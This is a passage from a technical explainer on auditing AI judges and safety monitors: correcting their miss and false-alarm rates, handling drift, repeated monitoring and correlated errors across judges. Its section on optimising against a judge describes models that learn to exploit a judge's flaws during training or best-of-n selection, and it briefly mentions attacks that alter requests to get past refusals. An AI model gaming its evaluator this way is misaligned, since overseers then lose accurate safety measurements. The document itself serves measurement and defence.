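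Ravikumar's study shows how this goes wrong in practice. He used a language model to judge whether recommended titles existed, counting an invented title as a positive. Across four models, the judge classed between 0.6% and 2.7% of film recommendations as invented. After the correction, three of the four rates were negative. Ravikumar attributes the negative rates to the audit set, which contained only three invented film titles, and he kept the uncorrected rates as his main results.

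Three labels leave the miss rate almost unknown. The judge caught all three invented titles, which at 95% confidence is compatible with missing as many as 63% of such titles. The negative corrected rates, however, come from the judge's error on genuine titles. The published counts imply that it wrongly rejected one of 40 genuine film titles, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Because of that single mistake, subtracting the false-alarm rate turns raw rates of 0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0% negative, and only the model with a raw rate of 2.7% stays above zero. Negative estimates make the problem visible, so an auditor who rounds them up to zero should say so.

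### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct a judge leaves the two error rates out of the formula. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average verdict on the unlabelled answers and adds back its average error on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i}_{\text{share flagged}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-\hat y_j\right)}_{\text{average error on labelled answers}}$$

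Here $y_j$ is 1 if the experts call answer $j$ unsafe, and $\hat y_j$ is 1 if the judge flags it. Suppose experts label 1,000 randomly chosen answers from the medical-advice assistant and call 20 unsafe, while the judge flags 65. The judge's flag rate is then 4.5 percentage points too high. If it flags 6.7% of the remaining answers, their estimated unsafe rate is 6.7 − 4.5 = 2.2%. This estimate does not divide by J, so a small J does not make it unstable.

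A refinement called PPI++ adds a correction to the experts' figure. The correction is a fraction $\lambda$ of the share of unlabelled answers the judge flags minus the share of labelled answers it flags. The best $\lambda$ here is about 0.26, so the estimate is 2.0 + 0.26 × (6.7 − 6.5), or about 2.05%. If the judge is useless, the best $\lambda$ is zero and the estimate is the experts' figure.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the variances. They prove that for a large random sample the Rogan–Gladen estimate always varies more than plain prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method beats PPI++ with the best $\lambda$. Their formulas give these standard errors for the running example, with 1,000 randomly chosen expert labels and about 100,000 judged answers:

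| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone, without the judge | 0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.82 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.70 |
| PPI++ | 0.39 |

Two of the three corrections are worse than ignoring the judge. In 1,000 answers, the judge makes about 51 errors, nearly all false alarms, while only 20 answers are unsafe. The number of errors therefore varies more from sample to sample than the number of unsafe answers, which is what the auditor wants to estimate. PPI++ avoids this problem by giving the judge little weight.

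Tests on real data show the same ranking. Chen and colleagues had two language models judge comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, and used a tenth of the human votes on those comparisons as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide under Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 under plain prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 under PPI++. These judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so the methods would differ less with a good judge.

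Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own method. If a judge is equally accurate on both classes, the Rogan–Gladen correction can beat using expert labels alone only when that accuracy is above about 85% and the prevalence is not too far from one half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

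They still prefer Rogan–Gladen because prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled answers are a fair sample of the answers under evaluation. If the audit set contains extra unsafe answers, the judge's average error on that set doesn't match its average error in live use. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so a change in the share of unsafe answers alone does not bias it. In a simulation where half the judged answers were correct but the share in the audit set ranged from 25% to 75%, Rogan–Gladen was the only one of five methods that stayed unbiased.

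This advantage matters less when the auditor controls the sampling. If experts label answers drawn from the same traffic with known probabilities, weighting corrects for uneven sampling and PPI++ is usually the better choice. Rogan–Gladen is mainly useful when the labeled answers come from a different source, but the auditor must then also assume that the judge's error rates are the same on both sets of answers.

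PPI++ estimates can also be far off. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than another model, but PPI++ estimated the gap at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals excluded the true gap. PPI++ relies heavily on the expert labels when a judge is this weak, so the most likely explanation is that the labelled questions differed from the rest.

### How many labels a judge can save

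Even the best correction saves fewer labels than one might hope. Dorner and colleagues show that if $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert labels, no unbiased method can do better than multiply the value of each label by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the system under test gets its answers right. Such a judge can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by at most half, however many answers it grades.

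This result is usually read as being about frontier models, where the newest system is probably better than any available judge. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, yes-or-no verdicts saved more than a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead, the saving also slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, which was only 5% less accurate than the judge.

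But the condition also holds for most audits of rare failures. The medical-advice assistant gives acceptable answers 98% of the time, while each judge agrees with the experts only 94.9% of the time. The squared correlation between a judge's verdicts and the experts' labels is 0.23, so 1,000 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts give about the same precision as 1,290 expert labels alone. To escape the limit, a judge would have to be wrong on fewer than 2% of all answers, so it could raise almost no false alarms. If it made half as many mistakes as the assistant, the limit would rise to a factor of four.

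The theorem concerns estimating an average from a uniform sample. Cleverer sampling could bring somewhat larger savings, and so could judges whose task is much easier than the system's. Judges are still useful in any case, because only a judge can screen all 100,000 answers and stop individual unsafe ones.

Some methods accept a little bias to make better use of few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the auditor knows only a range for each of the judge's error rates. Its method searches for the combination of prevalence, miss rate and false-alarm rate that best fits all the data while keeping both error rates within their ranges. The ranges are normally 75% credible intervals computed from the expert labels, so they narrow as labels accumulate.

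On tests that included a set of unsafe chatbot answers, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Splitting the answers into groups by the judge's confidence and giving each group its own ranges increased the reduction to about 30%. These figures correspond to reductions of only about 5% and 16% in the typical size of an error.

The danger is that a range may exclude the true rate. Shen and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which the auditor assumes a single value for each rate, and find that a wrong value causes a bias that more data does not remove. When failures are rare, the false-alarm rate again matters most. At a prevalence of 2%, a small error in its assumed value causes 49 times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. An auditor should therefore not take a range for the false-alarm rate from a vendor's brochure.

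### Finding out why a judge errs

A miss rate of 10% may come from a judge that is lenient with everyone, or from one that favours particular systems or long answers. The distinction matters because a judge that is equally lenient with every system may still rank them correctly. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, separate these causes with a regression in which people and AI judges grade the same answers. For a yes-or-no verdict, the terms from their examples combine into

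$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{grader } g \text{ flags answer } i)=\beta_0+\beta_g+\gamma_s+\delta_{gs}+\eta_g\,\ell_i$$

The logit turns a probability into a number that can take any value. The answer comes from system $s$ and has length $\ell_i$, and each of the other terms absorbs a different influence on the verdict:

- $\beta_g$ is the grader's general strictness. A judge with a lower value than the human graders is lenient.
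- $\gamma_s$ is the quality of the system, as all the graders see it.
- $\delta_{gs}$ is how much a particular grader departs from its usual strictness for a particular system. A judge that goes easier on its own developer's model than the other graders do has a self-preference.
- $\eta_g$ is how strongly length affects the grader's verdict. If length lowers the judge's chance of flagging an answer more than it lowers a person's, the judge has a length bias.

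The human grades let the regression separate a judge's bias from a model's quality. If a judge rates its own developer's model highly and people do too, the regression attributes the high rating to the model's quality. Without human grades, it could not distinguish one judge favouring a system from the other judges being biased against it.

The method can also explain low agreement. In one example, a standard measure of agreement among graders was below zero, which suggests that they were hardly applying the same criteria. When Dubois and colleagues corrected for each grader's average strictness, agreement rose substantially. The graders differed mostly in strictness, which is easier to fix than random error because the scale can be adjusted.

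All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how to fit and read the regression but not how biased real judges are. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short introduction to the method, points readers to free software for running it.

For an audit, the strictness term has the same weakness as percentage agreement. A judge with many misses and many false alarms may flag about as many answers as people do, and so appear neither lenient nor strict. The auditor can avoid this by adding the expert label as a term, which lets strictness differ between unsafe and acceptable answers. If the error rates vary with answer length, the auditor can measure them separately for short and long answers, correct each group and then average the results, as Lee and colleagues suggest in a conference poster. Each group needs enough labels of both classes, or the correction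 fails as it did for the film titles.

RAND's Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source tool, tests for such weaknesses by altering copies of answers and checking how the judge's verdict changes. The verdict should stay the same when the same content is reformatted, paraphrased, or made longer or shorter. It should reverse when the alteration means the answer no longer deserves its original label.

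These tests need few new expert labels, although somebody has to check that each altered copy still means what it should. They are good at exposing a judge that reacts to presentation, but they don't measure its miss rate on real answers. For example, a judge that always passes a drug dose given in the wrong unit will do so in every format and at every length, so it will look stable despite the error.

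## When measured error does not carry over to deployment

An auditor measures a judge's error rates on existing outputs, then relies on them for outputs that nobody has seen yet. Any later use of these rates, including the Rogan–Gladen correction, assumes that they are the same on the new outputs. This is true if the judge's chance of error depends only on whether an output is unsafe, but that chance usually also depends on the output's length, subject and type of failure. If the new outputs differ in these respects, the error rates change even though the judge is unchanged.

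### The bias of a reused correction

Suppose a judge of the medical-advice assistant misses 4% of short unsafe answers and 34% of long ones. If 80% of the unsafe answers in the audit set are short, the judge's miss rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 34% = 10%, as before. The developer then releases a version that writes longer answers, and now 80% of the unsafe answers are long. The miss rate rises to 28%, and the judge misses 560 unsafe answers a month instead of 200.

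Ameur and colleagues derive what such a change does to the corrected estimate. Let $m_0$ and $a_0$ be the miss rate and false-alarm rate on the audit set, and $m$ and $a$ the rates on the new outputs. The judge flags a share $f=\theta(1-m)+(1-\theta)a$ of the new outputs, but the auditor corrects this share with the old rates:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{f-a_0}{1-m_0-a_0}$$

Substituting for $f$ and subtracting the true share $\theta$ leaves the bias:

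$$B=\frac{\theta\,(m_0-m)+(1-\theta)(a-a_0)}{1-m_0-a_0}$$

In the example, $B$ is 0.02 × (0.10 − 0.28) / 0.85, or about −0.4 percentage points, so the estimated unsafe share falls from 2% to 1.6%. An auditor who watched only this estimate would conclude that the assistant had become slightly safer, even though the judge was missing nearly three times as many unsafe answers as before.

The false-alarm rate again matters more. If it also rose from 5% to 7%, the estimate would be 3.9%. If it rose only to 5.4%, the two changes would roughly cancel, and the estimate would be about right even though both rates used to calculate it were wrong.

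Comparisons between systems are even more fragile. The measured ranking of two systems reverses whenever the difference between their biases favours the worse system by more than the true gap. This happened in Fiedler's biology test when he used one set of error rates for both models. The correction put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen 2.5 7B (95% interval: 19 to 49 points behind), although Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

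Checking that J is similar for both systems helps, but it doesn't make it safe to reuse the correction. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the reused correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind although the two models were practically tied. Switching to PPI++ doesn't solve the problem, because Fiedler shows that when it uses labels from another model under the same assumption, it becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction.

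### How large the bias can get

Ameur and colleagues tested reuse on four agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, in a partly simulated benchmark. They gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates, so any remaining error came from differences between the agents' work. The largest bias was 24.5 percentage points. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time, and the correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs. When people instead labelled a random sample of each agent's own attempts, the largest bias was below 0.3 percentage points and the intervals contained the true success rate 94% to 95% of the time. Because the benchmark was partly simulated, these results show how badly reuse can fail but don't establish the typical size of the error.

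One way to address this is to measure the error rates separately for each kind of output, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided attempts into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, the kinds with at least five successes and five failures covered 21% of the new attempts. With 4,800 labels they covered 80%, and the estimates were still off by 7.7 points on average. Labelling a random 12% of the new attempts reduced the average error to about 2 points.

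Some new outputs may resemble nothing in the audit set. The auditor can then report a range for the success rate by assuming first that all such outputs fail and then that all succeed. In one example by Ameur and colleagues, these outputs were 20% of the total, and the range was 44.5% to 64.5%.

Evidence from real agents points the same way. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts review 1,302 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites, and compared the experts' verdicts with those of 12 judges. Ameur and colleagues quote an earlier analysis of these data, which they did not rerun. A positive here is a successful attempt, so sensitivity is the share of successes that the judge recognises:

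| Judge | Sensitivity, shortest third of attempts | Sensitivity, longest third (including attempts cut off at a limit) |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

An agent that reaches its goal by a long route would therefore get far too little credit. Correcting each agent's score with error rates measured on the other agents gave results that ranged from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low. Length may not be the cause, since long attempts could also involve harder tasks.

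Asking the same judge several times would not help much. If its verdicts were independent, taking the majority of three would raise a sensitivity of 84% to about 93% but lower one of 18% to about 9%, widening the gap between short and long attempts.

### Safety judges under changed conditions

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests four safety judges under changes of this kind. The judges classified four models' responses to harmful requests as harmful or harmless. The requests covered different topics and ranged from plain ones to ones that automated methods had altered to get past a model's refusals.

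The main comparison used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for every combination of model and prompt type, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Many of the judges' accuracies were close to that. Model and prompt type also interacted. For example, one judge was right on 45% of one model's responses to plain requests but on up to 58% of another's. Changing a judge's threshold could not have fixed this, because the scores themselves separated harmful from harmless responses poorly. For one judge and model, the chance that a harmful response scored higher than a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the prompt type.

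The paper compares this to a coin flip, but another judge had already flagged all 6,642 labelled responses. People found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, though the paper's percentages reverse these shares. Every harmless response is therefore a false alarm by that judge, and the data leaves out the plain refusals it passed, which are easy to classify.

Suppose an auditor takes the medical-advice assistant's answers that one judge flagged, draws equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones, and tests an exact copy of that judge on them. The copy flags them all and scores 50%, although it is right on 94.9% of all the assistant's answers. "Near chance" in the study means that the four judges could hardly tell the other judge's correct flags from its false alarms, not that they are wrong about half of all outputs.

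The result still matters for tests of attacks on models, because testers count flagged responses as successes. One attack method in the study samples up to 10,000 responses to a request and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate by the judge's count but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

### Optimising against a judge

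Picking the output with the best score favours good outputs, but also outputs that the judge overrates. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the judge overrates at least one of them. Suppose the developer of the medical-advice assistant has it redraft every answer that a judge flags until the judge passes it. About 0.2% of the delivered answers are then unsafe, down from 2%. But the judge has passed all of these unsafe answers, so its miss rate on delivered answers is 100%, and using it again to evaluate them would find nothing wrong.

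Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on programming problems. A small model wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged its own work. With a single program per problem, the share it accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. With the best of 16 selected using its verdicts, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

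Training has a similar effect. Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, with step-by-step reasoning switched off to keep its accuracy low. The share of its own answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. A control model trained on true correctness did not show this inflation.

The judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so the overstatement can only be small when a system is nearly always right. For the medical-advice assistant, the limit is two percentage points, but those two points represent the 2,000 unsafe answers the judges are meant to catch.

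Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tracked the error rate of fixed judges while a model trained on their scores. These results are for a model with half a billion parameters and four of the judges. An accepted wrong answer counts as a miss here, though Wang calls it a false positive.

| Judge | Miss rate before training | Miss rate in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy before | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
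|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 99% | 33% | 2% |

Performance fell less for better judges, but even the best one's miss rate nearly tripled. It accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. All these models are small, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current judges.

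A judge's overall accuracy is a poor predictor of which of its flaws a model will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest product of how often the model produced answers that exploited it and how often the judge accepted them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that when a model is trained to score highly with one judge, its outputs can also score highly with others, so replacing the judge after training may not solve the problem.

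In Zhou's mathematics tests, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, against 72% when it was only told to recompute the solution. This defence requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that software can match exactly, which medical advice rarely offers.

An error rate measured before such training or selection can therefore be out of date by the time the system is in use. An auditor should ask whether the developer used the judge, or a similar one, to train the system or to filter its outputs.

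### Labelling a random sample of live outputs

The most dependable remedy is to keep measuring on the outputs that the system produces in use. When there is a budget for human labels, Ameur and colleagues recommend this over their label-free method, which relies on three judges. Their estimator, called augmented inverse-probability weighting, has five steps:

1. For each live output $i$, predict the probability $q_i$ that it is unsafe, using the judge's verdict and earlier labels.
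2. Choose a probability $\pi_i$ above zero that experts will label the output, record it, and let a random draw decide.
3. Have experts label the selected outputs, with $y_i=1$ for unsafe and $y_i=0$ for acceptable.
4. Give each unlabelled output the score $q_i$, and each labelled output the score $q_i+(y_i-q_i)/\pi_i$.
5. Average the scores of all the outputs.

With $R_i=1$ for labelled outputs and 0 for the rest, the estimate is

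$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[q_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i-q_i)\right]$$

Dividing by $\pi_i$ weights the corrections in the same way as the audit set, so on average each correction counts once, which cancels $q_i$ and leaves $y_i$. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as no prediction uses the output's own label.

Take the assistant after its change to longer answers. The judge flags 6,340 answers and passes 93,660. The old audit predicts that 27% of flagged answers and 0.2% of passed ones are unsafe. Experts label a random 10% of the flagged answers, which is 634, and find 144 unsafe. They also label 1% of the passed answers, which is 937, and find 6 unsafe. The estimated number of unsafe answers is

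$$\underbrace{6{,}340\times0.27+93{,}660\times0.002}_{\text{predicted: }1{,}899}+\underbrace{\frac{144-634\times0.27}{0.10}}_{-272}+\underbrace{\frac{6-937\times0.002}{0.01}}_{+413}\approx 2{,}040$$

The true number is 2,000, and the reused correction would have given about 1,580. The same labels also give a new estimate of the miss rate. The 6 misses represent 600 answers and the 144 catches represent 1,440, so the estimate is 600 / 2,040, or 29%. The plausible range is wide because there are only six misses, but all of it, from roughly 13% to 48%, is above the old 10%.

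This audit takes about 1,570 labels a month, or nearly 80 hours of expert time at three minutes each. The judge reduces that time only to the extent that it predicts the experts' labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates that 65 labels can do the work of 200 when a judge grades 2,000 outputs and its verdicts explain 70% of the variation in the labels. In the original running example, the judge's verdicts explain only 23%, so the judge saves much less time.

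### Monitoring with repeated inspection

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look at a sample whose size the auditor fixed in advance. An auditor who checks the results every day and acts as soon as they look decisive has many chances to be misled. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 attempts and recalculated the interval after each attempt. The intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the streams. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that a common test for changes in a judge, repeated at every new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams with no change.

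A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate, however often the auditor looks. *CELEUS* (2026) builds one for model evaluation from e-processes, which work like a series of bets. For each candidate rate $\theta$, the auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against $\theta$ on every new output. If $s_i$ is the output's score from step 4 above, the money after $t$ outputs is

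$$K_t(\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda\,(s_i-\theta)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If $\theta$ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The auditor rejects any candidate whose bets reach 20, and the remaining candidates form the interval. Ameur and colleagues average bets that the rate is higher than $\theta$ with bets that it is lower. Their sequence contained the true rate throughout in 99.5% of the simulated streams.

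These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. They react slowly when selection probabilities are small, because $\lambda$ has to stay below the smallest $\pi_i$ to keep the money from going negative. If the smallest probability is 1%, one discovered miss can at most double the money.

Having people label the outputs whose true label is hardest to predict makes up for some of this. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten percentage points wide on Chatbot Arena, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. An interval that wide is useful for a win rate near 50%, but not for distinguishing a 2% rate of unsafe answers from a 4% rate.

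The judge may also change during monitoring, for example when its vendor updates the underlying model without notice. To detect this, Li has the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of human-labelled items. The items never change, so a shift in their grades must come from the judge. Regrading detected a real version change in all 60 test runs. But it can't show whether the assistant has begun to make a new kind of mistake, so the auditor still needs labels from live outputs.

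The guarantee for a confidence sequence assumes that the true rate stays constant, which Ameur and colleagues interpret as one frozen system working on independently drawn tasks. If the developer updates the assistant, the rate may change, and the auditor has to start a new sequence. The estimate for a completed month does not require a frozen system, because it covers only the answers given that month, whichever version produced them. But it does not cover a version released the next day, so auditors should label a larger share of outputs just after each release.

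## How far judges make the same mistakes

Fresh labels keep each judge's error rates up to date, but the auditor also needs to know whether the judges make mistakes on the same answers. The medical-advice assistant gives 2,000 unsafe answers a month. Two judges that each miss 10% of them would both miss about 20 if their misses were independent, and 200 if they always missed the same ones.

### From phi to joint misses

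Rearranging the definition of phi gives the share of unsafe answers that both judges miss:

$$m_{AB}=m_A\,m_B+\phi\sqrt{m_A(1-m_A)\,m_B(1-m_B)}$$

The second term is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If two judges each miss 10% of unsafe answers and their errors have a phi of 0.4, both miss 1% + 3.6% = 4.6% of those answers, or 92 a month instead of the 20 expected if their errors were independent.

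A pair of judges with a low phi can still jointly miss more unsafe answers than a more accurate pair with a higher phi. Two judges that each miss 30% of unsafe answers and have a phi of 0.2 jointly miss 13.2% of them. Two that each miss 10% and have a phi of 0.5 jointly miss 5.5%.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found this effect in real models. They had 15 open-weight models assess the same true and false claims, and used simple classifiers, called probes, to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so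 model family was a poor guide for choosing a pair.

The largest possible phi also depends on the miss rates. If one judge misses 10% of unsafe answers and another misses 5%, both can miss at most 5% of the answers, and phi cannot exceed 0.69. At that value the weaker judge catches nothing that the better one misses, but a reader could take 0.69 to mean that it catches some. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report phi as a fraction of its maximum. An auditor can prevent this misreading by always reporting the number of joint misses next to phi.

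### Agreement between verdicts is something else

Two judges often agree because both are right. Suppose half of an audit set is unsafe, and two judges each miss 10% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flag 5% of the acceptable ones. Even if their errors are independent, their verdicts have a correlation of 0.72, because both judges flag most unsafe answers and pass most acceptable ones.

High agreement between judges is therefore not evidence that they err independently or that they are accurate. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports correlations of 0.78 to 0.90 between three judges' scores and cites them as support for its judging method. Three accurate judges would produce such correlations, but so would three judges that all reward the same superficial features. One judge also scored about 0.12 higher on average than the other two, so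 the three judges' average scores cannot all be correct.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compares several measures of similarity between models. Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa between two models' answers both rise when the models become more accurate, even if their errors stay unrelated. The correlation between their errors, phi, does not have this flaw, but calculating it requires expert labels to identify the errors. Some methods can extract limited information about shared errors from unlabelled verdicts.

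### Misses and false alarms need separate figures

An auditor should calculate phi separately for unsafe and acceptable answers. In live use, each judge of the medical-advice assistant makes about 5,100 errors a month, of which 4,900 are false alarms. A single phi would almost entirely reflect the false alarms and could hide a strong correlation between misses.

Pooling unsafe and acceptable answers can also create a correlation between judges' errors that exists in neither group. For example, two judges might each miss 40% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 5% of acceptable ones, with errors that are independent within each group. In an audit set that is half unsafe, their pooled phi would be 0.18 because both judges err more often on unsafe answers.

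Medical statisticians separate cases in the same way. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyses results from patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The correlation (phi) between the two results was 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among those without. The first figure comes from only ten patients, one of whom tested negative both times, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Audits of rare failures have the same problem because they usually include many acceptable answers and few unsafe ones.

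### Estimating phi from overlapping labels

To estimate phi for misses, the auditor needs answers that experts have labelled unsafe and that both judges have graded. Suppose there are 300 of them:

| | Judge B misses | Judge B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A misses | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Judge A catches | 16 | 254 | 270 |
| Total | 30 | 270 | 300 |

Independent judges would jointly miss about three answers, but these two miss 14, which gives

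$$\phi=\frac{14/300-0.1\times0.1}{0.1\times0.9}\approx0.41$$

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 14 joint misses. The Wilson interval for the joint miss rate runs from 2.8% to 7.7%, or 56 to 154 of the assistant's 2,000 unsafe answers. With each judge's miss rate held at 10%, phi ranges from about 0.2 to 0.74 across this interval.

That range for phi is wider than it needs to be. A sample with more joint misses also has more misses by each judge, which raises the overlap expected by chance. A large-sample approximation that lets all the rates vary together gives a range of about 0.24 to 0.58. An auditor can also use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 300 answers from the audit set with replacement and recalculates phi each time.

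The same approximation helps plan the overlap. If the true rates are those in the table, 100 unsafe answers would give a range of about 0.12 to 0.70, and 1,000 about 0.32 to 0.50. Only unsafe answers count towards these totals, so the auditor will usually have to over-sample them, as when measuring a single judge.

The simplest plan is to have every judge grade every answer in the audit set. Expert labels are the expensive part, and running one more judge over a thousand answers usually costs little. But some judges are slow or expensive, and privacy rules may prevent a developer from sending certain answers to an outside vendor. If each answer goes to $r$ of $k$ judges chosen at random, any given pair shares on average a fraction

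$$\frac{r(r-1)}{k(k-1)}$$

of the answers. With nine judges and three per answer, the fraction is one twelfth, so 300 unsafe answers leave each pair with about 25. At the rates in the table, a pair would jointly miss about one of these, which is far too few for an estimate. Assigning the judges in fixed groups at least prevents some pairs from getting even less, since twelve groups of three can cover all 36 pairs exactly once.

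Pipelines that run their judges in sequence need to have both judges grade every audit answer, regardless of what the first one decides. If the second judge grades only the answers that the first one passed, the auditor can see how many of the first judge's misses the second one repeats, but not how often the second judge misses unsafe answers that the first one caught, so the auditor cannot calculate phi. Fanshawe and colleagues note that ignoring this kind of selection generally biases estimates of a test's accuracy.

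Selecting answers by the judges' flags is just as damaging. If experts label only answers that at least one judge flagged, the audit set leaves out the 14 joint misses in the table. Phi is then −0.06 instead of 0.41, and the judges seem to complement each other.

By contrast, mistakes in the expert labels raise phi. Suppose 3% of the answers that experts labelled unsafe are in fact acceptable, and each judge correctly passes 95% of these. Suppose also that each judge misses 7% of the truly unsafe answers, independently of the other. The audit would then show a miss rate of 9.6% for each judge and a phi of 0.26 for the pair, all of it due to the mislabelled answers. As with a single judge, a second expert should recheck the answers that both judges appear to have missed and a random share of the others.

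If either judge misses nothing in the overlap, phi is undefined because its formula becomes zero divided by zero. An auditor should record phi as unknown, not zero. The rule of three still gives an upper bound on the joint miss rate.

### Pairwise figures that cannot all be true

When each pair of judges has graded a different subset, their phi values can contradict one another. Suppose judges A, B and C each miss 100 of every 1,000 unsafe answers, and the measured phi is 0.8 for A and B, 0.8 for A and C, and 0 for B and C. A phi of 0.8 means that B shares 82 of A's 100 misses, and so does C. All three judges must therefore share at least 64 misses. But a phi of 0 means that B and C share only 10, so the three values cannot all hold for the same set of answers.

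Sampling error alone can cause such a contradiction, as can differences between the subsets, such as longer answers in one of them. The three pairs of judges in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* overlapped on 959, 595 and 463 items. Their three correlations are compatible, but the method did not guarantee this.

Statisticians usually test a correlation matrix by checking that none of its eigenvalues is negative. The matrix above fails because it has an eigenvalue of −0.13. A common repair sets negative eigenvalues to zero and rescales the matrix, which here changes the three correlations to 0.72, 0.72 and 0.03. The repaired matrix passes the test but is still impossible for yes-or-no errors. The two correlations of 0.72 would require B and C to share at least 49 misses per 1,000, but a phi of 0.03 means they share only 13.

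A better repair is to recalculate the figures from the verdicts. If all the judges grade the same answers, every phi comes from a single table of verdicts, and the figures are always compatible. This takes more runs of the judges but no new expert labels. If some verdicts are impossible to obtain, the auditor can use only the answers that every judge has graded, which reduces the sample, or fit one model of all the judges' errors to the incomplete table. Fitting a model uses all the data but depends on the model's assumptions about the missing verdicts.

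### Why separate judges fail together

Some answers are hard for every judge. The judge in an earlier example missed 4% of short unsafe answers and 34% of long ones, and 80% of the unsafe answers were short. Suppose a second judge has the same rates, and the two judges' errors are independent within each length group. Across all unsafe answers, the phi between their errors is still 0.16, because both miss long answers more often.

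The reason for the overlap doesn't affect how many unsafe answers get through now, but it helps predict what happens when conditions change. If the assistant starts writing longer answers and 80% of the unsafe ones are long, 186 unsafe answers a month get past both judges instead of 49. Phi falls from 0.16 to 0.07 because the higher miss rates increase the overlap expected by chance, so an auditor who tracked only phi would think the pair had improved.

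The right remedy also depends on why the judges make the same mistakes. Replacing one judge can help if the two share an unusual flaw, such as having learned the same false claim about a drug, but it helps much less if the answers are hard for any language model to judge.

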